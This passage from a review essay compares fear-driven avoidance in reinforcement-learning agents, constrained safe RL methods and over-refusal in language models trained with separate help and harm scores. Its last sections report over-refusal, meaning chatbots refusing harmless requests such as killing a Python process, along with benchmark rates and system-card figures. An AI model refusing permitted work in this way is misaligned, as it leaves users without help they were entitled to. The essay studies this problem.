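strength of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(action)

The agent usually takes the strongest action but sometimes tries others. F depends only on where the agent is, so fear favours withdrawal even where withdrawing doesn't help. The model counts each pain twice, once in Q and again in F.

Suppose an instrumental learner values stepping forward at 0.6 and withdrawing at 0.2, and the expected pain is 0.5. Those values already account for the pain, and the learner still favours stepping forward.

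| Weight on fear (ω) | Strength of stepping forward | Strength of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

A weight of 0.1 leaves the agent's choice unchanged, a weight of 0.5 shifts it towards withdrawal, and at 0.9 what the agent has learned about its actions has almost no effect on the choice.

Mahajan and colleagues propose that the weight should depend on uncertainty. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its recent prediction errors, ignoring whether they were good or bad:

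Ω ← Ω + c(|δ| − Ω)

ω = κΩ, up to a maximum of 1

Here c sets how quickly the average changes, and κ converts the average into a weight on fear. If κ is 5 and the errors average 0.12, the weight is 0.6 and the agent in the example withdraws. Once its predictions improve and the errors average 0.04, the weight is 0.2 and the agent steps forward, though it still remembers that it can be hurt there.

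The measure is easy to compute but crude. In the simulations, an unexpectedly large reward raises the weight on fear as much as an equally unexpected pain does. The running average and the predictions of pain also start at zero, so fear has no influence until something has hurt the agent, whereas the mice that fled from the robotic monster didn't need to be hurt first.

### Three fixed weights and a flexible one

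The main simulation places an agent in one corner of a grid, with a goal worth 1 in the opposite corner and some squares that cause a pain of 0.1. Moves go in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time and sideways otherwise. Mahajan and colleagues measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 attempts and efficiency by the total number of steps, and averaged the results over ten runs.

With a fixed weight of 0.1, the agent was somewhat safer than one without fear. A weight of 0.5 was the safest of the three, but the agent needed more steps. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both safety and number of steps. An attempt ended only when the agent reached the goal, so an agent that kept retreating wandered for a long time and suffered more pain.

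The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with a weight of 0.5, and much more efficient. Its fear was strong early on and weakened with experience, but the weight settled at 0.42 rather than near zero because some moves always went sideways, which kept producing errors. The agent responded to this permanent randomness as if it still had something to learn. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between different kinds of uncertainty.

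When the goal moved to another corner after 500 attempts, the flexible agent found it efficiently, while an agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 kept more rigidly to its earlier behavior. The best fixed weight differed across further mazes, including one with a deadly moving predator, but a flexible agent could do well in each.

The agents with fear had two large advantages in these results. First, Mahajan and colleagues tuned c and κ separately for each maze, so they claim only that good settings exist. Second, they determined which moves count as withdrawal by training an agent in the same maze with only punishments. This gave the agents with fear information about where the pain was that the agent without fear never received. Mahajan and colleagues treat this training as a stand-in for evolution, but an animal's inherited reflexes rarely fit one particular place so well.

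### A reward behind a patch of pain

Another simulation used a T-shaped maze with a reward of 0.1 on the left and 1 on the right. To reach the larger reward, the agent had to cross squares that caused a total pain of at least 0.5. Mahajan and colleagues calculate that, allowing for the delay, going right was only slightly better. The agent without fear went each way about equally often.

As the fixed weight on fear rose, agents increasingly took the smaller reward. They also visited the right side less, so the value of the reward there didn't spread back along the path. Fear therefore changed the values the instrumental learner acquired as well as the agent's behavior. This is the hot stove effect again, except that the reflex keeps the learner away rather than a low estimate.

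Mahajan and colleagues see the fear system's lasting memory of pain as a benefit because it roughly limits losses. That limit would matter if the painful squares could cripple the agent, but in this maze they couldn't. The agent also lost little by avoiding them, because the options were nearly equal. The T-maze is therefore better evidence that fear distorts learning than that it makes an agent give up a lot.

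The drawback of a high fixed weight is clearer in a maze with three routes, each with a different amount of pain. Raising the weight to 0.7 made agents safer, but above 0.7 they could suffer more pain and take more steps. At 0.9, they spent more time on the longest route, which was painless, and the value of the goal spread poorly through the maze.

The most direct simulation of excessive avoidance gave the agent a new action, staying still, in a place where doing so kept hurting. An attempt ended after 100 steps if the agent hadn't reached a goal some way off. An agent with constant fear often stayed where it was and accumulated pain, while an agent without fear reached the goal. The flexible agent overcame its fear and reached the goal efficiently. Mahajan and colleagues compare the stuck agent to people with chronic pain who avoid movement that would help them, and to the quarter of rats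 in one experiment that failed to escape a shock because they froze.

They predict from this that patients may avoid too much because their fear fails to decline when the world becomes predictable, rather than because it is always too strong. If so, therapy should teach patients to tell controllable threats from uncontrollable ones instead of trying to reduce fear everywhere.

### Twenty-eight people and some jellyfish

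Mahajan and colleagues tested the flexible model on 28 healthy people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and took on one of four colours. The person had to either touch it or pull their hand back, and might then receive a painful electric shock. Each shock was set at 80 per cent of the strongest level the person had agreed to tolerate.

Touching was the right response to one colour of jellyfish, and withdrawing was the right response to another. The right response led to a shock 20 per cent of the time and the wrong one 80 per cent. In the first half of the experiment, the other two colours led to shocks half the time whatever the person did. In the second half, one of these became safer to touch and the other safer to avoid. If people reduce their fear when outcomes become more predictable, they should withdraw less automatically in the second half.

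People learned the task reasonably well. They received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 for someone who responded at random and about 66 for someone who chose correctly every time from the start.

The simple measures of behaviour did not show the predicted effects. The tendency to withdraw in the first half narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and the evidence for an effect on reaction times was weaker (p = 0.09). The more important prediction was that these tendencies would decline as outcomes became more controllable, but neither choices (p = 0.76) nor reaction times (p = 0.15) showed a significant decline. Mahajan and colleagues explain that their measure of choices can't distinguish a withdrawal caused by fear from one made at random to see what happens.

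They then compared four learning models using a score that estimates how poorly each would predict data it was not fitted to, so a lower score is better.

| Model | Score for choices | Score for choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Learning only | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| Adding a general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| Also adding fixed fear | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| Also adding flexible fear instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

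The model with flexible fear fitted best in both cases. Fixed fear improved the fit only a little. A general preference, which for most people was for touching, improved it much more than either kind of fear.

This evidence is suggestive, but the model could fit better for another reason. The weight ω both adds fear and shrinks the learned values, which the formula multiplies by 1 − ω. When ω falls, those values count for more and choices become less random. People's choices usually become less random as they learn a task anyway. A model with fixed fear and steadily less random choices might fit as well, but the comparison didn't include one.

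Uncertainty also only fell during the experiment, so practice and predictability changed together. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would make some outcomes less predictable in the second half. They also recorded sweating and brain activity, which might have provided an independent sign of fear, but people's movements made the recordings unusable.

### Would one system do?

Mahajan and colleagues concede that an instrumental system alone might produce similar behaviour if it were more sensitive to punishment, so they don't claim that the separate fear system is necessary. They suggest it may be how the brain implements that sensitivity, partly because researchers know much more about which brain regions are involved in fear learning than about which are involved in sensitivity to punishment.

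A designer could multiply every punishment by three while the agent is inexperienced and lower the multiplier as its predictions improve. The simulations don't include such an agent, so they can't show that a second system is responsible for the results. They do support the narrower idea that an agent should be more cautious when it predicts poorly than when it predicts well.

A separate system might still help in ways that a multiplier on pain wouldn't, because it keeps a record of pain that rewards can't cancel, and its reflex can influence the agent before the agent has learned which actions are dangerous. But the reflex kept the agent in a painful place when moving would have helped. A single learner that gave pain more weight would have had a stronger incentive to leave, if it had found the way out.

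### Fearful cars

Researchers on autonomous driving have used similar terms for quite different methods. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, FNI-RL, which draws on the amygdala. One agent drives, maximising reward while keeping its total fear below a limit. A second agent interferes to make that fear as large as possible, which exposes the driver to dangerous situations during training. Rong and colleagues criticise FNI-RL because its fear depends only on the current state, so it can be the same for a safe manoeuvre and a risky one.

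In Brain-SAD, the car predicts what will follow from an action it might take. Several neural networks imagine the next few moments of traffic, and the system averages the risk of collision and the uncertainty that they predict:

fear = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

The fear value then changes two running totals. One, named after norepinephrine, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, rises with fear. The other, named after serotonin, rises with 1 − fear and represents calm. When the serotonin total is higher, the car uses a long-term policy with critics for reward and cost and a limit on the cost. When the norepinephrine total is higher, the car switches to an emergency policy that replaces risky actions with safe ones such as braking.

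Suppose the norepinephrine and serotonin totals have equal weights and both start at 0.5. At each step, they keep 80 per cent of their value and add 20 per cent of their input. If fear is 0.3, norepinephrine becomes 0.46 and serotonin 0.54, so the car drives normally. If fear is 0.9, norepinephrine becomes 0.58 and serotonin 0.42, so the car switches to the emergency policy.

This arrangement uses little neuroscience. If both totals fade and grow at the same rates, as in the example, a single running average of fear would control the switch just as well. Training can give them different rates, but the formula still doesn't depend on how the real chemicals work. Treating serotonin as calm also conflicts with theories that link it to punishment, although it is closer to the finding that serotonin neurons fire more when an animal expects reward.

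The switch between policies has a better biological parallel. Deakin and Graeff, for example, thought that the brain handles distant and immediate threats differently, and a car also needs a faster response when a crash is close. The rest of Brain-SAD is mostly constrained reinforcement learning and prediction under new names. Rong and colleagues report that the system succeeded more often than existing methods, completed its tasks faster and recovered from collisions sooner. The shorter completion times suggest that the car wasn't generally too timid. But these results are for the whole system, so they don't show that the brain-inspired parts produced the improvement.

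### Which faults appeared

In the simulations by Mahajan and colleagues, the clearest signs of excessive avoidance came from agents with strong, fixed fear. With a fear weight of 0.9 in the main grid, agents suffered more pain and were also slower. The same could happen with weights above 0.7 in the maze with three routes. At those settings, fear reduced the agents' reward without making them safer. They also stopped gathering information about places where they had to go through pain to reach a reward. The agent that stayed still while in pain showed the fixed withdrawal reflex from the earlier checklist, since its protective response caused the harm.

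In all of these faults, a reflex overrides the learner, so they don't show that separate predictions cause excessive avoidance. The klDMP experiments suggest the opposite, because klDMP's best-documented failure was too little avoidance.

The two groups left several other possible faults untested. Mahajan and colleagues used the same learning rate for fear and for instrumental values, so their simulations don't show what happens when an agent learns faster from harm than from reward. They moved the goal but didn't remove the pain to see how long the agent's avoidance lasted. Neither they nor Wang and Uchibe compared an avoidable danger with an immediate one, which would show whether the worst-case rule makes an agent too pessimistic about its later choices. The groups also didn't force a fearful agent to revisit a place that had become safe, which would simulate exposure therapy.

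## Constrained reinforcement learning and over-cautious agents

In Mahajan and colleagues' flexible agent, the weight on fear depended on recent prediction errors. More often, engineers who want to limit harm use a weight that depends on the harm itself, rising while the harm exceeds a limit and falling while it stays below. This method can also produce agents that are too cautious or not cautious enough, even though it involves no fear or reflexes.

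### A price on harm that adjusts itself

The agent has a reward critic and a cost critic, and the designer sets a limit b on the average cost. A number called the Lagrange multiplier, written λ, acts as the price of one unit of cost. The actor learns to maximise

J(π) − λ(C(π) − b)

where J(π) is the expected reward and C(π) the expected cost. After each round of training, λ changes in proportion to the gap between the cost and the limit, with η for the step size:

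λ ← λ + η(C(π) − b), or 0 if that comes out negative

Suppose a risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 4, a safe action has a reward of 2 and no cost, and the limit on average cost is 1. An agent that takes the risky action a quarter of the time has an average cost of 1. Its average reward is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4, the most the limit allows. The matching multiplier is 2, because the risky action is then worth 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, the same as the safe one. The agent prefers the risky action if the multiplier is lower and the safe action if it is higher.

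If λ starts at 0 and η is 0.1, the agent begins with the risky action. Each risky round exceeds the cost limit by 3, so λ rises by 0.3. After seven rounds λ reaches 2.1 and the agent switches to the safe action, which lowers λ by 0.1 per round. After that, if the agent plays safe whenever the two actions are tied, it takes the risky action in one round out of four. The long-run average cost equals the limit, but the first seven rounds and every later risky round exceed it.

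*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by also capping the cost of each action according to how much of the budget remains. A fixed cap of 1 would rule out the risky action in the example and lower the reward to 2.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost, rather than one for the combined score, because the Lagrange multiplier λ may change quickly during training.

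### When the cost estimate is wrong

Suppose the cost critic estimates the cost of the risky action at 8 instead of 4. To keep the estimated average cost within the limit, the agent can take the action only an eighth of the time. Its reward falls from 4 to 3, and its true average cost is 0.5, half the allowed amount. The multiplier settles at 1, since 10 − 1 × 8 = 2. A designer who watched only the multiplier would see a lower penalty on harm and might not suspect that the agent was too cautious.

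If the critic instead estimates the cost at 2, the agent takes the risky action half the time. It earns 6, and its true cost is twice the limit.

Both results assume the multiplier responds to the critic's estimates. Stooke and colleagues instead update it from the costs the agent actually incurs, which can correct such errors. If the estimate stayed at 8, the multiplier would still settle at 1, but the agent would take the risky action a quarter of the time, because the measured cost matches the limit only at that rate. However, measuring the current policy's cost requires fresh experience. Off-policy methods reduce the need for fresh experience by learning from what earlier policies did, and they often rely on the critic instead.

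Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that errors in the cost estimate can do more damage than errors in the reward estimate. If a reward critic overestimates every action's value by 3, the best action still looks best. Now suppose the risky action has a true cost of 4, the safe action has a true cost of 0, and the limit is 1. A cost critic that overestimates both by 3 puts them at 7 and 3, so both actions appear to exceed the limit and the multiplier keeps rising.

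Measured costs can't fix the problem if the critic misses a harm entirely. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example in which the training data never included a rare harm, so the cost model predicts zero cost for both the safe and the unsafe action. The agent breaks the limit and the multiplier rises, but any multiple of zero is zero, so the agent's choice stays the same. If the model later learned that the unsafe action had even a small cost, the multiplier might by then be so high that the agent would become too cautious and avoid the action almost completely.

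### A multiplier that overshoots

Agents built from neural networks change gradually, so the multiplier can climb well past the right value before their behaviour adjusts. Suppose it reaches 5 in the example. Each safe round lowers it by only 0.1, so the agent earns 2 instead of 4 for about 30 rounds. If the critic also overestimates the cost as 8, the multiplier has to fall below 1 before the agent tries the risky action again, which takes about 40 rounds. Until then, the agent gets no data that could correct the estimate, as in the hot stove effect.

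Unlike the people who stopped going to parties, this agent eventually tries again, because the multiplier keeps falling while the agent is under its limit, although training may end first. If the limit is zero, the multiplier never falls, because no policy can cause less than zero harm. One early accident then raises the penalty for harm for the rest of training.

Stooke and colleagues traced overshoot to the way the usual rule adds up past violations, which keeps the multiplier high after the violations stop. They replaced it with PID control, a standard technique for machines such as thermostats:

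λ = K_P × (current excess cost) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

or 0 if that comes out negative. The three K values set how strongly the multiplier responds to each term. If costs run 3 above the limit for five rounds and then return to it, a K_I of 0.1 adds 1.5 to the multiplier, and that amount remains afterwards. A K_P of 0.5 also adds 1.5, but only while the violation lasts.

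In simulated robot tasks, the K_P term damped the swings in cost while keeping rewards relatively high. A large K_I also removed the swings, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less. An agent can therefore lose reward because its caution changes too quickly, even if its cost critic is accurate. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) develops another controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper treats both earlier rules as special cases of this controller.

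A multiplier that is harmless in one task can be far too high in another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks. The largest value that preserved at least 75 per cent of the unpenalised reward was 1 in one task, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. When the multiplier adjusted automatically, it usually peaked within three episodes and then declined slowly. Similarly, a risky round in the worked example raises the multiplier three times as much as a safe round lowers it.

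### How much of the budget agents use

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in 2,480 training runs. They used eight simulated tasks in which robots had to avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. At two cost limits per task, they compared the usual rule, PID control and the best fixed multiplier from an earlier search. The table shows the average reward in three cases, with the average cost in brackets.

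| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Usual rule | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling near a boundary, limit 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Reaching a goal among hazards, limit 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit, limit 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

In the circling task, the agent with a fixed multiplier used less than a fifth of its cost budget but earned almost as much reward as the best agent, so its caution was not excessive. The four-legged robot with a fixed multiplier is a better example of excessive avoidance. It incurred almost no cost but performed very poorly, while the robot with PID control earned a reward of 3,332 within the same cost limit. However, the fixed-multiplier robot's results varied enormously between runs, so a few failures may account for its low average.

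In the goal task, two of the agents earned little reward, but this may be unavoidable under a strict limit. The agent with PID control earned over three times as much by incurring nearly three times the permitted cost. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, average costs exceeded the limit in 4 cases with the usual rule, 7 with PID control and 7 with the fixed multiplier. Some of these violations were tiny, and Spoor and colleagues tested only one PID setting, with K_D at zero. Still, agents often broke their limits, so excessive caution is not the only problem with this method.

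### Why agents underestimate harm

In some standard methods, the cost critic's estimates tend to be too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested PID control and another common method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. In both, the critic's estimates during training were consistently below the average true cost over 1,000 episodes.

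The cause is partly statistical. When an agent exceeds its limit, training pushes it towards the actions with the lowest estimated costs, and the critic has often underestimated those costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 4, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates is 3 in three cases out of four and 5 in the other, for an average of 3.5. Temporal-difference learning then passes this error back to earlier states, where it can build up.

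Rare harms make the problem worse. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found that when simulated robots only occasionally ran into hazards, critics underestimated costs early in training and the robots exceeded their limits. Li and colleagues concluded that poor cost estimates were a bigger obstacle in these tasks than the way the robots explored.

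An agent that successfully avoids danger can also forget it, because it collects few new examples of danger. As Gao and colleagues recount, Zachary Lipton and others observed in 2016 that agents periodically return to dangerous states after forgetting them. Lipton's team added a model of "intrinsic fear" to prevent these repeated catastrophes. Wang and Uchibe address a similar shortage of data by storing painful experiences separately.

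Gao and colleagues' own remedy is to give the agent a memory of recent unsafe states. The agent adds an extra cost to any state that resembles one in the memory, and shrinks it when its estimates become too high. In simulated navigation and running tasks, this greatly reduced violations while keeping rewards similar to those of other methods. Adding the same constant to every estimate worked less well than targeting states that resembled unsafe ones, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

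### Pessimism about uncertain costs

Wu and colleagues correct low estimates by training several cost critics and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty:

cautious estimate = average estimate + k × standard deviation

If two critics estimate the cost of a route at 5 and 7, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 1. With k at 2, the cautious estimate is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. In the experiments, a higher k generally reduced costs, but setting it too high also reduced reward. With k at zero, agents exceeded their cost limits much more often, and in two tasks they never learned to stay within them.

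To avoid permanent caution, Wu and colleagues also changed the penalty so that it weakens when the estimated cost is below the limit and strengthens when the estimate is above it. This steadies the policy, so the agent collects more data about similar behaviour. The critics' estimates then gradually converge, which shrinks the margin for uncertainty.

The earlier conservative safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2021) makes a pessimistic estimate of each proposed action's risk, and the agent draws another action from its policy if the estimate exceeds a threshold. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such methods can make exploration too conservative. A fixed threshold, unlike a multiplier that can fall, does not relax to let the agent return to an action it wrongly rejected.

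The trade-off is sharper in offline learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of past data. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) notes that such data can make costs look too low, and that a cautious upper estimate improves safety but leaves fewer policies to choose from. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares seven offline methods, including its own, PLS. On a running task, one method earned a reward of 0.79 at a cost of 5.52, while PLS earned almost the same reward, 0.78, at a cost of only 0.77. Another method incurred no cost but earned a reward of just 0.01, and it couldn't collect new data that might show whether it was too cautious.

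### An agent that takes neither route

McCarthy and colleagues tested for excessive caution with a maze that has two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. The guard is present 15 per cent of the time in one version and 10 per cent in another, so the short route's average cost is 4.7 in the first and 3.8 in the second, both below the limit of 5.

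An agent that considers only the average should take the short route, and such agents did so in every run. McCarthy and colleagues wanted an agent that keeps its conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, below the limit. That average is 20 for the short route, so the agent should take the long one. But a standard risk-averse agent learned to do so in only 60 per cent of runs with the more frequent guard and 30 per cent with the rarer one. It could get stuck taking neither route, even though it lost a point for each of the first 32 steps and gained 16 for reaching the goal.

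McCarthy and colleagues think that the agent overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the mistake. Their remedy, ORAC, uses disagreement between critics in the opposite way from Wu and colleagues' method. During exploration, it raises the agent's reward estimates and lowers its cost estimates by margins that grow with the disagreement. If two critics estimate the long route's cost at 5 and 7, subtracting twice the standard deviation from their mean gives 4, which is below the limit, so the agent is more likely to try the route. This optimism affects only what the agent tries during training, and the policy it learns remains risk-averse.

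ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the frequent guard and in eight of ten with the rare one. These are improvements of only four and five runs, but they are large for such a small sample and in the same direction. The experiment is good evidence that poor exploration can cause excessive avoidance, although the claim that the agent overestimated the cost is an inference from its behaviour.

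The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. In a simulation of a building that had to stay comfortable during power cuts, ORAC scored −1,299, compared with −1,418 for the standard risk-averse agent. An agent that considered only average costs scored −606 but exceeded the cost limit. ORAC therefore recovered about 15 per cent of the reward lost to risk aversion, and some of the remaining loss may be unavoidable for an agent that stays within the limit.

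### Cars that wait too long

Optimistic exploration doesn't always prevent excessive caution. Li and colleagues trained simulated cars with a version of ORAC and with their own method, COX-Q, then tested each on 2,000 drives in three kinds of traffic. A drive timed out if the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

| Traffic | ORAC version: collisions | ORAC version: timeouts | COX-Q: collisions | COX-Q: timeouts |
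|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 97 | 887 | 99 | 0 |
| Intersection | 18 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| T-junction | 28 | 86 | 21 | 5 |

When overtaking, the ORAC version failed to finish nearly half its drives but had only two fewer collisions. This avoidance was excessive because it barely improved safety. An agent can also be over-cautious after training even if it was unsafe during training. The ORAC version crashed or left the road 3,215 times while training for this task, compared with 1,665 times for COX-Q.

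The two methods differ mainly when an exploratory change would raise both the estimated reward and the estimated cost. COX-Q then looks for a change that improves one without worsening the other. The results suggest that this works better than weighing the two, but Li and colleagues trained each method only once in the driving tasks, so another run might not produce 887 timeouts.

Another remedy, described in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), is to start the agent with a cautious policy and track the costs it incurs. The agent can try a new policy as long as it could still switch back to the cautious one and finish within its cost limit. If the limit is 5, the agent has incurred 1, and the cautious policy would add at most 2 more, the agent can incur up to 2 while exploring. It can safely explore more as it gathers data.

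### Comparing these faults with anxiety

The agent stuck in the maze probably shares a mechanism with some clinical avoidance. If McCarthy and colleagues are right, the agent avoided the long route because it overestimated the cost, and the estimate stayed wrong because the agent avoided the route. This loop would resemble the hot stove effect and Mahajan's model of injury. ORAC and exposure therapy both break it by getting the learner to try what it avoids. The forced trials in the earlier checklist would test more strictly whether missing information keeps the agent stuck.

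Pessimism about uncertain costs is a looser match. It resembles the overly pessimistic starting beliefs in the injury model, but Wu and colleagues add their margin deliberately, to offset cost estimates that would otherwise be too low. The faster learning from punishment found in people with anxiety or depression is also different, because it is a reaction to harm that has happened rather than an assumption about harm the learner knows little about.

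An overshooting multiplier resembles anxiety only superficially. It makes the agent more cautious about every cost, and the caution outlasts the violations, as a person might stay on edge after a fright. But the multiplier responds to the gap between total cost and a limit that a designer chose, and the accounts of anxiety discussed earlier contain no such limit. Gao and colleagues' "flashbulb memory" of danger is also less like human memory than its name implies. It stores unsafe states from the previous version of the policy and replaces them as the policy changes.

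Risk aversion isn't necessarily a fault, in people or in agents. An agent that takes the long route to avoid a rare cost of 20 is doing what its designer asked. The agent that takes neither route fails by its own standard, because the long route would have stayed within its risk limit and earned more reward.

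## Language models trained with separate scores for help and harm

A user who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. A chatbot that refuses to explain how is failing at something its developers meant it to help with, which is a typical case of over-refusal. Some researchers train language models with one score for helpfulness and another for harm, so over-refusal might seem to be excessive avoidance caused by the separate scores.

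### Tuning a model on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it useful or careful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R that fits these choices. The usual assumption is that

chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

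If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also links the two policies in klDMP, keeps the model's writing close to what it was before this training.

A single score is awkward when someone asks how to become a serial killer, because a full, well-organised answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer. People who have to choose the better response must decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more, and they won't all decide the same way.

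### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Workers agreed on 69 per cent of helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of safety judgements, but on only 62 per cent when they had to give one overall preference.

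The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The harm rankings and the labels train a cost model, whose score C is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. The labels are needed because a ranking can show that one answer is more harmful than another, but not whether either is acceptable.

These two models score finished answers, so they correspond to the food and the shock, not to the rat's critics. During training, critics estimate what score an unfinished answer will get. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, estimates each step's effect on reward and on cost separately, so it has separate critics as well as separate scores.

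Dai and colleagues would have liked to forbid every harmful answer, but this is hard to enforce in training. They limited the average instead:

maximise the average of R, subject to the average of C + d ≤ 0

where d makes the limit stricter or looser. As in other constrained methods, a Lagrange multiplier λ sets the price of harm. Safe RLHF-V also divides the combined score by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost always add up to 1, like the weights in Mahajan's model of fear. With λ at 0.25, reward has 80 per cent of the weight, and with λ at 4 it has 20 per cent.

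A limit on the average cost still allows some harmful answers. With d at 0, a model may give one harmful answer with a cost of 4 for every four very safe answers with a cost of −1.

The experiment started with Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53 per cent of the test prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure fell to 2.45 per cent. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find new prompts it handled badly. Human judges also found the final model more helpful, by a margin that implies they would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89 per cent of the time. But Dai and colleagues designed many of the test prompts to provoke harm, so these results are little evidence of how the model handles harmless requests that look dangerous.

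The Safe RLHF paper also compared its method with simpler ones. A model trained on the single overall preference became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. However, the workers had answered a different question when giving that overall preference, so Safe RLHF's clearer labels may explain the result just as well as its separate scores do.

In another test, they kept both models but trained on R − νC, with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF. This is a little surprising, because a fixed weight should favour the same answers as a multiplier that has settled at that value. Perhaps the best weight lay between the values they tried, or changing the weight as the model improves helps.

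### Successors

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) introduces PbCRL, a method meant to better estimate rare, severe costs. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model to the model it started from.

| Training method | Preferred for helpfulness | Preferred for harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
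| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% |

Adding a cost model also improved helpfulness, and training on helpfulness alone made the model somewhat safer. The paper concludes that the two qualities tend to go together in language, unlike speed and avoiding collisions in a robot. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), however, found that methods that focused on harmlessness typically lost a lot of helpfulness. Both results could be right if a weak model can improve in both ways at first and only later has to trade one for the other.

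Other successors to Safe RLHF change the limit on harm or how they enforce it. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, because limiting only the average leaves a loophole. Its models were more robust to safety violations than Safe RLHF's and about as helpful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs help against harm as the model generates text.

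### Measuring over-refusal

This research mostly uses two test sets. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts, and OR-Bench has 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic, in ten categories. A model's over-refusal rate is the share of such prompts that it refuses.

The grader has to recognize indirect refusals as well as direct ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses OR-Bench's grading scheme, which sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told its human graders to count a response as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main information, or if it dwelt on risks without addressing the request.

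A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these tests, so researchers also need to measure how often a model helps with harmful requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 7,664 prompts to six models and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

### Rates in 2026

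Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives results for several models on the company's own prompts, which cover 16 sensitive areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model both without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) and with the one used on its chat site, which includes safety instructions.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, chat site | Harmful requests handled safely, no instructions | Harmful requests handled safely, chat site |
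|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The instructions made every model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Suppose Fable 5.1 receives 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 100 of them harmful. The instructions would prevent about five unsafe answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. They are worthwhile if an unsafe answer is at least seven times as bad as a needless refusal. Otherwise, they make the model avoid too much.

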